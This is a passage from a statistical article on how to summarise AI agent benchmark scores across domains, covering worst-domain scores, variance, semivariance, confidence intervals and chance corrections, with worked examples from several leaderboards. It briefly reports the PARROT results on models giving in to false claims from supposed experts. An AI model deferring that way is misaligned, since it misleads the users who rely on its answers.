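| GPT-5.5 | 54.7 | Business | 38.0 | 19 of 50 |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.1 | Education and science | 34.7 | 17 of 49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.7 | Law | 31.4 | 11 of 35 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro moves from fourth place to second, ahead of GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5.5 scores higher in seven of the eight domains, including education, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro does worst. GPT-5.5 ranks lower only because its worst score, 19 correct answers out of 50 in business, is slightly below DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 19 out of 49 in education. One more correct answer in business would have raised GPT-5.5's score there to 40% and put it in second place.

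The worst-domain score depends only on the lowest domain. In this example, Gemini-3.1-Pro could answer every question in the other seven domains correctly, and its worst-domain score would still be 41.0%. A developer who trains for this score can raise it only by improving the lowest domain.

An agent's worst domain can also change with the harness. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in three harnesses on 13 questions per domain. It scored lowest in business with the simple harness, in health with OpenHands and in law with OpenClaw. Law was tied for its best domain with OpenHands. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved from the simple harness to OpenHands, its overall score rose from 46.2% to 51.9%, but its worst-domain score fell from 38.5% to 30.8%, a difference of one question.

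Newer models can also rank differently by average and by worst domain. On the current APEX-Agents leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon has a lower average than Gemini 4 Carbon, but both do worst in law, and Argon scores higher there, so it has the better worst-domain score. A bank choosing between them by that score would pick Argon, even though a bank has little reason to care about legal tasks.

### Summaries that use more of the scores

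Evaluators can keep the emphasis on weak domains without relying on a single one. Let p_(1) be an agent's lowest domain score, p_(2) the next lowest, and so on. The mean of the lowest k domains is

L_k = (p_(1) + p_(2) + … + p_(k)) / k.

L_k is the worst-domain score when k = 1 and the domain-weighted average when k = D. For any k, it is the agent's expected score under the least favourable task mix in which no domain supplies more than 1/k of the tasks, because that mix takes 1/k of its tasks from each of the k lowest domains. If a company knows that no field will exceed half its work, it can expect at least 72.5% from agent A, the mean of the two lowest domain scores (55% and 90%), instead of 55%. Jo and colleagues' training method allows a similar restriction, which limits how far the mix may move from the proportions in the training data.

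A low percentile suits tests with many domains. To find the 10th percentile, an evaluator can sort the domain scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.10 × D, rounded up, where D is the number of domains. For the 1,334 Amazon reviewers, that is the 134th lowest score. With eight domains, the 10th percentile is the lowest score and the 25th is the second lowest. A percentile doesn't depend on how low the scores below it are, so the model could have misread every review by the 133 lowest-scoring reviewers without changing the reported figure.

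The power mean uses every domain but gives low scores more influence:

M_r = [(p_1^r + p_2^r + … + p_D^r) / D]^(1/r).

The power mean with exponent r is the ordinary average when r = 1 and approaches the lowest score as r becomes more negative. With r = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is 75.3% for agent A and 80% for agent B. A small gain in domain d then raises the result in proportion to 1/p_d², where p_d is the score in that domain. GPT-5.5 scores 38.0% in business and 62.9% in law on AGORA, so an extra point in business counts 2.7 times as much as one in law. The drawback is that r has no direct interpretation for a buyer, who can say how much of the firm's work is in law but not whether r should be −1 or −5. A single score of zero also makes the result zero for any negative r.

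| Model | Lowest domain | Mean of lowest two | Second lowest (25th percentile) | Harmonic mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 41.0 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 | 49.0 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 34.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.8 | 40.4 | 42.0 | 46.3 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.4 | 32.7 | 34.0 | 39.0 | 39.7 |

GPT-5.5 returns to second place on all three softer summaries. With the power mean, DeepSeek-V4-Pro overtakes it only when r falls to about −18, where the mean depends almost entirely on the lowest domain score.

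DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 are closer. GLM-5.1 has two poor domains, business and education, and scores 50% or more in the other six. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no score that low but reaches 50% in only three domains. It leads on the mean of each model's lowest three domains, by 41.5% to 40.9%, and trails on the mean of the lowest four, by 42.6% to 43.5%. Users have a reason to prefer DeepSeek-V4-Pro if their work might fall mostly in one or two fields, and GLM-5.1 if it is broader.

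### Splitting and merging domains

A worst-domain score also depends on how finely the test's makers divide the tasks. Splitting a domain can never raise the worst-domain score, because the old domain's score is a weighted average of the new ones, so at least one new score must be as low or lower. For example, when ten medical specialties replaced a single medical score of 80%, the lowest specialty scored 55%. If every task were its own domain, any agent that failed once would have a worst-domain score of zero. Merging domains, by the same reasoning, can never lower the score.

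Worst-domain scores are hard to compare between tests with different numbers of domains. A benchmark with 26 domains will tend to produce a lower worst-domain score than one with three, even if the agents and the tasks are equally good.

The effect can decide a ranking. Guo and colleagues condensed several occupational classifications into eight domains and grouped manufacturing with technology and software. Another team might have included business in that group too. GPT-5.5 would then have 53 correct answers out of 105 in the combined domain, or 50.5%, and its worst domain would be education, at 49.0%. Gemini-3.1-Pro would still have 41.0% in finance. With the same answers, GPT-5.5 would move from third place to first.

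An imperfect division can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment after replacing the person's gender with whether the person wore lipstick and adding four unrelated features, such as eyeglasses, which turned four groups into 64. The model trained with these groups scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four, compared with 86.7% for training with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training. For an agent test, it is safer to fix the domains before seeing any results and to compare worst-domain scores only when the division is the same.

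### A weak agent or a hard domain?

An agent may score low in one domain because the tasks there are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that detects heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Detection is harder in regions where farmers grow wheat more densely, so a lower score there doesn't show that the model has learned less about those regions.

Koh and colleagues also examined a case where they could separate the two explanations. Using records of police stops in New York, they trained a model to predict whether a pedestrian was illegally carrying a weapon. They set it to find 60% of all the weapons and measured what share of the people it flagged had one. The share was 7.5% in the Bronx, the lowest of the five boroughs. If fitting the other boroughs had made the model worse in the Bronx, training it on Bronx stops alone should have helped, but the share was then 7.4%.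 They suggest that outcomes in the Bronx are harder to predict from the information in the records.

An agent's lowest score can come from a domain that is hard for most agents. In NatureBench, a test of scientific research, Claude Opus 4.7 did worst in biomedical modelling, where it scored 21.4% and the median agent scored 17.9%. GPT-5.5 did worst in molecular design, where it and the median agent both scored 18.2%.

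A faulty grader can produce a low score too. Suppose an agent answers 90% of tasks correctly in every domain, but the grader for legal tasks rejects a fifth of the correct answers. The agent's legal score is then 72%, and law looks like its weakest domain.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, address the difference in difficulty for medical models. Hospitals give patients different combinations of tests, and some combinations reveal little about the outcome. A model's loss will be high for those patients however well it learns, so worst-group training may concentrate on a group it can't help. Konti and colleagues instead use the excess loss, which is a group's loss minus an estimate of the lowest loss a model could achieve for that group. They estimate this lowest loss on the low side for most of their data, because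 too high an estimate would hide some of the possible improvement.

An evaluator can apply the same idea to agents by choosing a reference score b_d for each domain and reporting the largest shortfall:

S = max(b_1 − p_1, b_2 − p_2, …, b_D − p_D).

By the same worst-mix argument, the agent's expected score is at most S points below the reference for any task mix. If the reference is the best agent in each domain, S is the most a user could lose by relying on this agent for everything instead of sending each kind of work to the best agent for it. The reference doesn't affect a ranking by average, because it shifts every agent's average by the same amount, but it can change a ranking by worst case by changing which domain is worst.

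On AGORA, Gemini-3.1-Pro has the smallest maximum shortfall from the best agent, at 15.4 points in finance. Four other models have larger maximum shortfalls, all in business: 30.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 34.0 each for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, and 38.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gemini-3.1-Pro scores 72.0% in business, and no other model exceeds 42.0%. GPT-5.5's low business score therefore looks like a weakness, at least in the simple harness, since another model solved many more of the same questions.

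The result depends heavily on which agents are compared. Without Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.5's largest shortfall would be 4.0 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would be 16.9, which reverses their order. A single exceptional competitor can make every other agent appear to have a serious weakness.

Human experts provide a reference that stays the same when the list of agents changes, but testing them is expensive. The graduate researchers who attempted 40 AGORA questions did only five in each domain. They got all five finance questions right and GPT-5.5 got one, a shortfall of 80 points. But with five questions, each is worth 20 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.8% on all 39 finance questions, so the shortfall is weak evidence of its ability in finance. In health, the researchers got three of five right, the same as GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. The researchers were also not professionals in the eight fields,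 and professionals might have scored higher.

A small shortfall doesn't make an agent good enough to use. The best agent in NatureBench's biomedical domain has no shortfall from the other agents, but it scores only 35.7%.

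## What does variance between domains tell us, and when does it mislead?

Measures of spread describe how far apart an agent's scores are across all domains, whereas the worst-domain score depends on only one. They don't show how high the scores are, so an agent can have zero variance even if it gets only 5% of tasks right in every domain.

### Four measures of spread

Let p̄ be an agent's domain-weighted average. The between-domain variance is

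s² = [(p_1 − p̄)² + (p_2 − p̄)² + … + (p_D − p̄)²] / (D − 1).

The standard deviation, s, is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the scores. The gap is the highest domain score minus the lowest. The coefficient of variation, s / p̄, is the standard deviation as a fraction of the average.

Agent A's scores of 95%, 90% and 55% differ from their average of 80% by 15, 10 and −25 points. The squares of these differences add up to 950, and dividing by D − 1 = 2 gives a variance of 475 and a standard deviation of 21.8 points. The gap between the best and worst domains is 40 points, and the coefficient of variation is 0.27. Agent B scores 80% in every domain, so all four measures are zero. Some researchers divide by D instead of D − 1, which would give A a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

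The coefficient of variation is undefined when an agent's average is zero. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), which measures how much an agent's results vary when it repeats a task, avoids this by keeping only the tasks on which every model in a group makes some progress. The rule also stops models that give trivial answers from looking consistent. Applying it to domains could discard useful information. In AGORA, the test of document work in eight domains, the weakest model scored zero in architecture, finance and health. The rule would remove all three domains for every model, including finance, where Gemini-3.1-Pro does worst.

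### What variance adds to the average and the minimum

Two hypothetical agents take a test with five domains. Agent E scores 60%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 100%, and agent F scores 60%, 60%, 80%, 100% and 100%. They have the same average (80%), the same worst-domain score (60%) and the same gap between their best and worst domains (40 points). Only the standard deviation, 14.1 points for E and 20.0 for F, reflects F's second weak domain.

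The standard deviation also limits how much the task mix can matter. If a user's tasks come from the domains in shares w_1 to w_D, the agent's expected score differs from its average by no more than

s × √(D − 1) × √[(w_1 − 1/D)² + … + (w_D − 1/D)²].

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last factor measures how far the user's mix is from an equal one. For a company whose work is 20% medical, 20% legal and 60% technical, this factor is 0.327, which gives a limit of 10.1 points for agent A. A's expected score actually falls by 10 points, from 80% to 70%. The limit for agent B is zero.

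The average is a good forecast of how an agent will perform for any user whose tasks resemble the test's, as long as the variance between domains is low. If the variance is high, the agent will do much worse than the average for some users and much better for others, and users need the domain scores to tell which group they are in. Part of the measured variance comes from chance, and an evaluator has to subtract that part.

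### Low variance among weak models

On AGORA, the models with the least variance are mostly the weakest. All figures in the table except the coefficient of variation are in percentage points.

| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Gap | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 59.1 | 10.9 | 31.0 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.7 | 8.3 | 24.9 | 0.15 |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.1 | 9.2 | 24.5 | 0.18 |
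| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8 | 5.3 | 16.4 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.7 | 5.6 | 15.5 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11.5 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 0.48 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 6.2 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 1.06 |

Qwen3.5-9B has the smallest standard deviation across domains and Gemini-3.1-Pro the largest, but Guo and colleagues warn that a small spread among scores near zero isn't a sign of balance. The coefficient of variation ranks the three weakest models as the least even, but it isn't reliable for them either. Qwen3.5-9B answered only 11 of the 362 questions correctly, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could change its coefficient considerably.

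When an agent's average score is near 0% or 100%, its scores can't vary much between domains. With three domains and an average of 50%, the most uneven scores possible are 100%, 50% and 0%, which have a standard deviation of 50 points. With an average of 5%, the most uneven scores are 15%, 0% and 0%, which have a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The maximum is the same for an average of 95%, with scores of 100%, 100% and 85%. Researchers call these floor and ceiling effects.

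Qwen3.5-9B averaged 2.8% across eight domains, so its standard deviation could not have been above about 7.9 points, which would have required scoring about 22% in one domain and zero in the other seven. Even that limit is lower than Gemini-3.1-Pro's actual standard deviation of 10.9. Floor and ceiling effects also complicate comparisons over time. As models improve from very low scores to middling ones, their variance can rise because scores have more room to differ, and it can fall again as they approach 100%.

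A clearer example is *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025), which tested whether 22 models would give in to a confident false claim. The models answered 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 domains, each in two versions. The second version added a statement from a supposed expert, such as a physician or an attorney, that a wrong option was correct. The follow rate is the percentage of questions on which the model chose that option, so a lower rate is better.

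| Model | Overall follow rate (%) | Lowest and highest domain (%) | Variance between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 0 and 9 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2 | 6 and 15 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 80.3 | 43 and 98 | 219 |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 94.0 | 84 and 100 | 20 |

The variances in the table are calculated from the published domain rates. The paper's own figures of 5, 8, 181 and 27 lead to the same conclusion. Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave in more often than GPT-4 in all 13 domains, yet its variance is less than a tenth of GPT-4's.

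GPT-4's variance is high largely because it did much better in elementary mathematics than in any other domain. It gave in on 43% of elementary mathematics questions and at least 66% in every other domain. Without elementary mathematics, its variance would be about 101, less than half as high.

Celebi and colleagues interpret the low variance of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 as a sign that resistance to pressure carries over from one kind of knowledge to another. The follow rates are better evidence for this. GPT-5 gave in on no more than 9% of the questions in any domain, and with rates so close to zero, its variance was bound to be small.

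PARROT also shows that the coefficient of variation, unlike the standard deviation, depends on whether an evaluator counts failures or successes. Calculated from follow rates, it is 0.77 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, which makes GPT-5 look far less consistent. It is 0.03 for GPT-5 and 0.73 for Qwen when calculated from the percentage of questions where the model did not give in.

### When a worse agent gets a better score

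An evaluator who wants both a high average and even scores could combine them by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average:

p̄ − λs.

With λ = 2, agent A gets 80 − 2 × 21.8 = 36.4. If its developer lowered its medical and legal scores to 55%, the same as its technical score, the average would fall from 80% to 55%, but the standard deviation would fall to zero, so the combined score would rise from 36.4 to 55. Users with medical or legal work would be worse off, and nobody would be better off. For these scores, the worse agent gets the higher combined score whenever λ is above 1.15.

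The measure can also penalise an improvement. If A's medical score rises from 95% to 100% and its other scores stay the same, the combined score falls from 36.4 to 34.4. In general, a small improvement in domain d lowers the result when

(p_d − p̄) / s > (D − 1) / (λD).

With three domains and λ = 2, an improvement lowers the measure in any domain whose score is more than a third of a standard deviation above the average. An improvement never lowers the measure if λ is at most 1/√D, which is 0.58 for three domains and 0.35 for eight, but a penalty that small has much less influence on the ranking.

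The problem also occurs with real scores. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compares 22 frameworks (software toolkits for building agents), all using the same model, GPT-5.2. The three benchmarks cover mixed reasoning puzzles, school mathematics and school science.

| Framework | Puzzles (%) | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus two standard deviations |
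|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Agents-Python | 91.1 | 44.3 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 27.4 | 21.1 |
| Agency-Swarm | 34.6 | 37.6 | 27.5 | 33.2 | 5.2 | 22.9 |

Agency-Swarm does worse on every benchmark, by more than 50 points on two of them, but ranks higher on the combined measure. It also has the lowest coefficient of variation of the 19 frameworks with complete results. The paper cautions that a low coefficient doesn't imply good performance and should be read together with the average and standard deviation.

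Even the high variance of the better frameworks may not reflect a real weakness. Thirteen of them scored between 44.2% and 44.6% in mathematics, which is surprisingly low and uniform for GPT-5.2 on school word problems. A shared fault in the set-up or grading could explain this, although the paper attributes the low scores to weak mathematical reasoning.

The worst-domain score never improves when an agent gets worse, because the lowest score can't rise if no domain score rises. The average, the mean of the lowest k domains and the power mean have the same property. However, agent A's worst-domain score is 55% both before and after the change, so unlike the average, it doesn't reflect the lost medical and legal ability.

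### Counting only the shortfalls

Variance treats a score far above the average in the same way as one equally far below it. Semivariance counts only scores below a target t:

V_t = [max(t − p_1, 0)² + … + max(t − p_D, 0)²] / D.

The semideviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall from the target. With a target of 80%, agent A falls short only in technical work, by 25 points, so its semideviation is √(625/3) = 14.4 points. The worse version of A falls short by 25 points in all three domains, so its semideviation is 25. Subtracting twice the semideviation from the average gives 51.1 for the original agent and 5 for the worse one. With a fixed target and any λ of zero or more, lowering an agent's scores can't improve its result, because a lower score never reduces a shortfall.

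On AGORA, with a target of 50%, the semideviation is 3.2 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 4.3 for GPT-5.5, 5.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 6.9 for GLM-5.1 and 11.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The three weakest models have values between 39 and 47, so they no longer look like the best. The order still depends partly on the target, and raising it to 60% moves GLM-5.1 ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A buyer can set the target at the success rate an agent needs to be worth using.

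If the target is the agent's own average, a worse agent can again score higher. Agent A's average happens to be 80%, so its semideviation is still 14.4 points, but the worse version now has no shortfall. With λ = 2, the original scores 51.1 and the worse version scores 55. With λ = 1, they score 65.6 and 55, which is the right order. Any λ from zero to one avoids this problem, because raising one domain's score by a small amount h raises the average by h/D and the semideviation by at most h/D.

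These results have counterparts in finance, where investors compare portfolios by average return and risk. One portfolio has second-degree stochastic dominance over another if every investor who prefers more money and dislikes risk would consider it at least as good. With D equally weighted domains, one agent dominates another in this sense exactly when the mean of its lowest k domain scores is at least as high for every k from 1 to D. Agent A meets this condition against its worse version, with means of 55% against 55% for k = 1, 72.5% against 55% for k = 2 and 80% against 55% for k = 3.

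A ranking based on average and variance can contradict stochastic dominance, as it does here. *Semivariance and Stochastic Dominance* (1974) concludes that semivariance around a fixed point agrees with stochastic dominance better than variance does, with one minor exception for portfolios that have the same average and semivariance. *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* shows that semideviation is also consistent with stochastic dominance if its weight stays within a limit.

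### Is consistency a better measure of medical safety?

In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) argue that variance and minimum scores indicate clinical reliability better than the average alone. They gave eleven models 690 medical scenarios from nine domains, including clinical accuracy, privacy and ethical reasoning. They made some scenarios harder by changing the wording or the patient's demographic details, removing context or adding conflicting information. GPT-5 first assessed each response against a seven-dimension rubric, and human reviewers checked about 10% of them, including all the high-risk ones. Scores ranged from 0 to 1.

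| Model | Mean | Standard deviation across scenarios | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.050 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.070 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.068 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.936 | 0.076 | 0.42 |
| CALM v2 | 0.935 | 0.106 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.091 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.00 |

When two models have similar means, the standard deviation can reveal a real difference between them. GPT-4o Mini and CALM v2, for example, have almost identical means, but CALM v2 has a higher standard deviation and a much lower minimum.

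Across all eleven models, however, the standard deviation adds little information beyond the mean. Ranking the models from highest to lowest mean gives nearly the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest standard deviation, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical orders). A ceiling effect probably explains much of this. Most scores are close to the maximum of 1, so a model with a high mean must have few low scores, which also keeps its standard deviation low.

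The standard deviation is also poor at detecting rare, severe failures. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o have nearly the same standard deviation, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-4o never scored below 0.47. If Claude Opus 4.1 had just one zero among its 690 responses, removing it would lower the standard deviation only from 0.070 to about 0.059. The minimum shows the failure directly, so the study's results support reporting minimum scores more strongly than they support reporting variance.

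These standard deviations measure differences between scenarios, not between domains. A model that failed one scenario in ten in every domain would vary considerably across scenarios but not at all across domains. Feier and colleagues report domain-level standard deviations below 0.07 for X-BAI, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but these models also have the three highest means. The researchers all work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, and GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

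### Penalising variance during training

Researchers have also used variance to train models. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a method called V-REx, which minimises

R_1 + R_2 + … + R_m + β × Var(R_1, R_2, …, R_m),

where R_1 to R_m are the model's losses in m training domains and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0, only the total loss matters. The aim is to make the model work in new domains. If it relies on a shortcut that works better in some training domains than in others, its losses will differ, and the penalty pushes it towards features that work equally well in all of them.

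The researchers tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits, which a model had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). In the two training domains, a green digit had an 80% or 90% chance of being high. In the test domain the chance was 10%, so a model that relied on colour would usually be wrong. Because the labels contained deliberate errors, a model that used only the digit's shape could get at most 75% right.

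| Training method | Accuracy in training domains (%) | Accuracy in test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Worst-group training | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |

V-REx lowered accuracy in the training domains by about 16 points, much as the developer of agent A lowered its medical and legal scores. The drop under V-REx was useful because the extra accuracy had come from a shortcut that failed in the test domain, but making a finished agent worse at medicine and law has no such benefit.

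Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when some domains are noisier than others. The model can't reduce its loss in the noisy domains, so the penalty may lead it to make "equally bad predictions everywhere". V-REx did poorly on such tasks in their experiments.

The large gain on coloured digits also depended on favourable conditions. The settings came from earlier work, and the researchers note that some results involved tuning on the test domain. They then tried V-REx on four datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark that let them choose settings using only the training domains. On DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, V-REx scored 52.1% and standard training scored 52.0%. On the other three datasets, which contain ordinary images, the two methods scored within one percentage point of each other.

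## How much of the difference between domains is chance?

A benchmark contains a sample of the tasks an agent could meet in each domain. Another sample would have produced different scores, so even an agent that is equally good in every domain will have somewhat uneven scores. In AGORA, chance probably accounts for a little under half of the variance in Gemini-3.1-Pro's domain scores and more than four fifths of the variance in GPT-5.5's.

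### The standard error of a domain score

Suppose an agent would get a share π of all the tasks in a domain right, and a test contains n of those tasks, chosen independently. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the result of one task has mean π and variance

π(1 − π)² + (1 − π)(0 − π)² = π(1 − π).

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers has variance nπ(1 − π). Dividing the count by n gives the domain score and divides the variance by n². The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

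SE = √[π(1 − π) / n].

Evaluators don't know π, so they use the observed score p in its place. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 7.5 points with 45 tasks (about the average number in an AGORA domain) and 2.5 points with 400. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

With 13 tasks, the standard error of a 50% success rate is almost 14 points. Guo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 13 AGORA finance questions under three conditions. It got six right with only the finance documents, two with all eight collections in labelled folders, and six with all the documents in one unsorted folder. The unsorted folder should have been the hardest condition, so the drop to two was probably bad luck.

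*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error with every score. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. This works well for large tests but not for small ones. If an agent gets five out of five tasks right, the estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the agent's true score is exactly 100%.

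Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the method on simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They advise against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and add that each part of a large benchmark needs its own interval. By that standard, every AGORA domain is too small. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which for z = 1.96 is

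[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

Five correct answers out of five give a confidence interval of 57% to 100%. GPT-5.5 scored 19 out of 50 in AGORA's business domain, which gives an interval of 26% to 52%.

### Why the lowest score is too low and the gap too wide

The lowest observed score can't be higher than the observed score in the domain where the agent is truly weakest. That domain's observed score is right on average, so the lowest observed score is on average at or below the true minimum. By the same argument, the highest observed score is on average too high, and the gap between the two is too wide.

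The bias is largest when the agent is equally good in every domain, because differences between the scores are then due only to chance. If sampling errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the lowest of eight scores is expected to fall 1.42 standard errors below the true value, and the lowest of three is expected to fall 0.85 below it. The table applies this to an agent that would get 50% of all tasks right in every domain.

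| Domains | Tasks per domain | Expected lowest score (%) | Expected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 43.7 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 45 | 39.4 | 21.2 |
| 3 | 400 | 47.9 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 400 | 46.4 | 7.1 |

With eight domains of 45 tasks, an agent equally good in every domain would, by chance, appear to have a weak domain at about 39% and a gap of about 21 points. On AGORA, the measured gap is 24.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 16.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The bias in the worst-domain score almost disappears when one domain is far worse than the others, because bad luck in another domain will rarely produce a lower score.

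Small domains are also more likely to have the highest or lowest score, because chance affects their scores more. For an agent that scores 50%, the standard error is 9.3 points on AGORA's 29 architecture questions and 5.9 points on its 71 agriculture questions.

Researchers who study whether models treat groups of people equally face the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups. All six measures of disparity they tested, including the gap and the variance, exaggerated the true differences, and the exaggeration grew as the same people were divided into more groups.

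### Subtracting chance from the variance

For the variance, an evaluator can calculate the expected exaggeration and remove it. Let π_d be the true score in domain d, p_d the observed score and e_d = p_d − π_d the sampling error, with variance v_d. The errors average zero, so the expected value of the observed variance s² is the variance of the true scores plus the expected variance of the errors. If ē is the mean error and the errors are independent,

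E[(e_1 − ē)² + … + (e_D − ē)²] = (v_1 + … + v_D) × (D − 1)/D.

Dividing by D − 1 leaves the average of the v_d, so the corrected between-domain variance is

τ² = s² − (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_D) / D,

with v_d estimated as p_d(1 − p_d)/n_d. Lum and colleagues trace the formula to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran. If the result is negative, they replace it with zero.

GPT-5.5's sampling variance in the business domain is 0.38 × 0.62 / 50 = 0.0047, or 47.1 squared points. Its average sampling variance over all eight domains is 57.75. Subtracting that average from the observed variance of 68.92 leaves a corrected variance of 11.17, or a standard deviation of 3.3 points. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the same calculation gives 118.75 − 55.12 = 63.63, or a standard deviation of 8.0 points.

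| Model | Observed standard deviation | Expected from chance alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 10.9 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.6 | 7.5 | 0 |

Both DeepSeek models' scores vary less across the eight domains than expected from chance alone. The models could still be better in some domains than in others, because sampling errors can hide real differences.

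The corrected figures are uncertain because they are based on only eight scores. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, a rough 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from zero to about 21 points. By a chi-square test, an agent with equal true scores in every domain would look at least as uneven as Gemini-3.1-Pro about 4% of the time, as GLM-5.1 12% of the time, and as each of the other three more than 20% of the time. Because five models are being tested, the significance threshold should be 1% instead of the usual 5%, and none of them meets it.

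Chance is a weaker explanation for current results on APEX-Agents. Across the three professions, with 80 tasks in each, Gemini 4 Carbon's scores have a standard deviation of 9.3 points before the correction and 8.5 after it. An agent with equal true scores in all three professions would look this uneven about once in 200 tests. The probability may be higher than that, because tasks from the same fictional project share files and may not be independent, and Carbon is only one of many models on the leaderboard.

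Calculating an interval for the corrected variance takes some care. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and recalculates the measure each time. Each draw adds a second round of chance on top of the first. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 groups of equal size and real differences between them, 95% intervals contained the true variance only 15.4% of the time without any correction and 67.6% with the usual one. When they subtracted both rounds of chance, the figure rose to 94.9%. If p* is the score in a resampled domain of n tasks, the double correction replaces its sampling variance with

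2p*(1 − p*)/n − p*(1 − p*)/n².

They then applied the method to a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data. Judging by the uncorrected intervals, the share of high earners the model identified differed by race and by age. After the double correction, the intervals for both race and age included zero.

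### The business questions

AGORA's two leading models differ most in business, where Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 36 of 50 questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 19. Each answered 179 of the other 312 correctly, so Gemini-3.1-Pro's entire overall lead comes from business.

If the two models were equally good at business questions, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.0012 by Fisher's exact test. But business stands out only because it has the largest difference of the eight domains. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying the probability by eight, which gives about 0.01, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. Comparing every pair of the five stronger models in every domain would make 80 comparisons and raise the figure to about 0.09. The correction is somewhat too strict here, because comparisons that share a model are related. The difference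 is therefore probably real, but it is less certain for someone who found it by searching the whole table for a striking result.

Fisher's test also treats the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of these differences. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so the subtraction cancels much of the luck in which questions were chosen. An evaluator with the question-by-question results could probably make a stronger case that the difference is real.

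Even a real difference between domains may apply only to the tested harness, as GPT-5.5's higher business score in OpenHands suggests. But that rise, from 5 to 10 correct answers out of 13, is uncertain. If the two runs are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 11% of the time, before correcting for the other seven domains.

### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

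Running an agent several times on each task reduces run-to-run variation but not the error that comes from having few tasks. Miller separates the two. Let x_i be the agent's chance of solving task i, Var(x) the variance of these chances across tasks, and R the average variance between runs of the same task. With K runs per task, the score's variance is

[Var(x) + R/K] / n.

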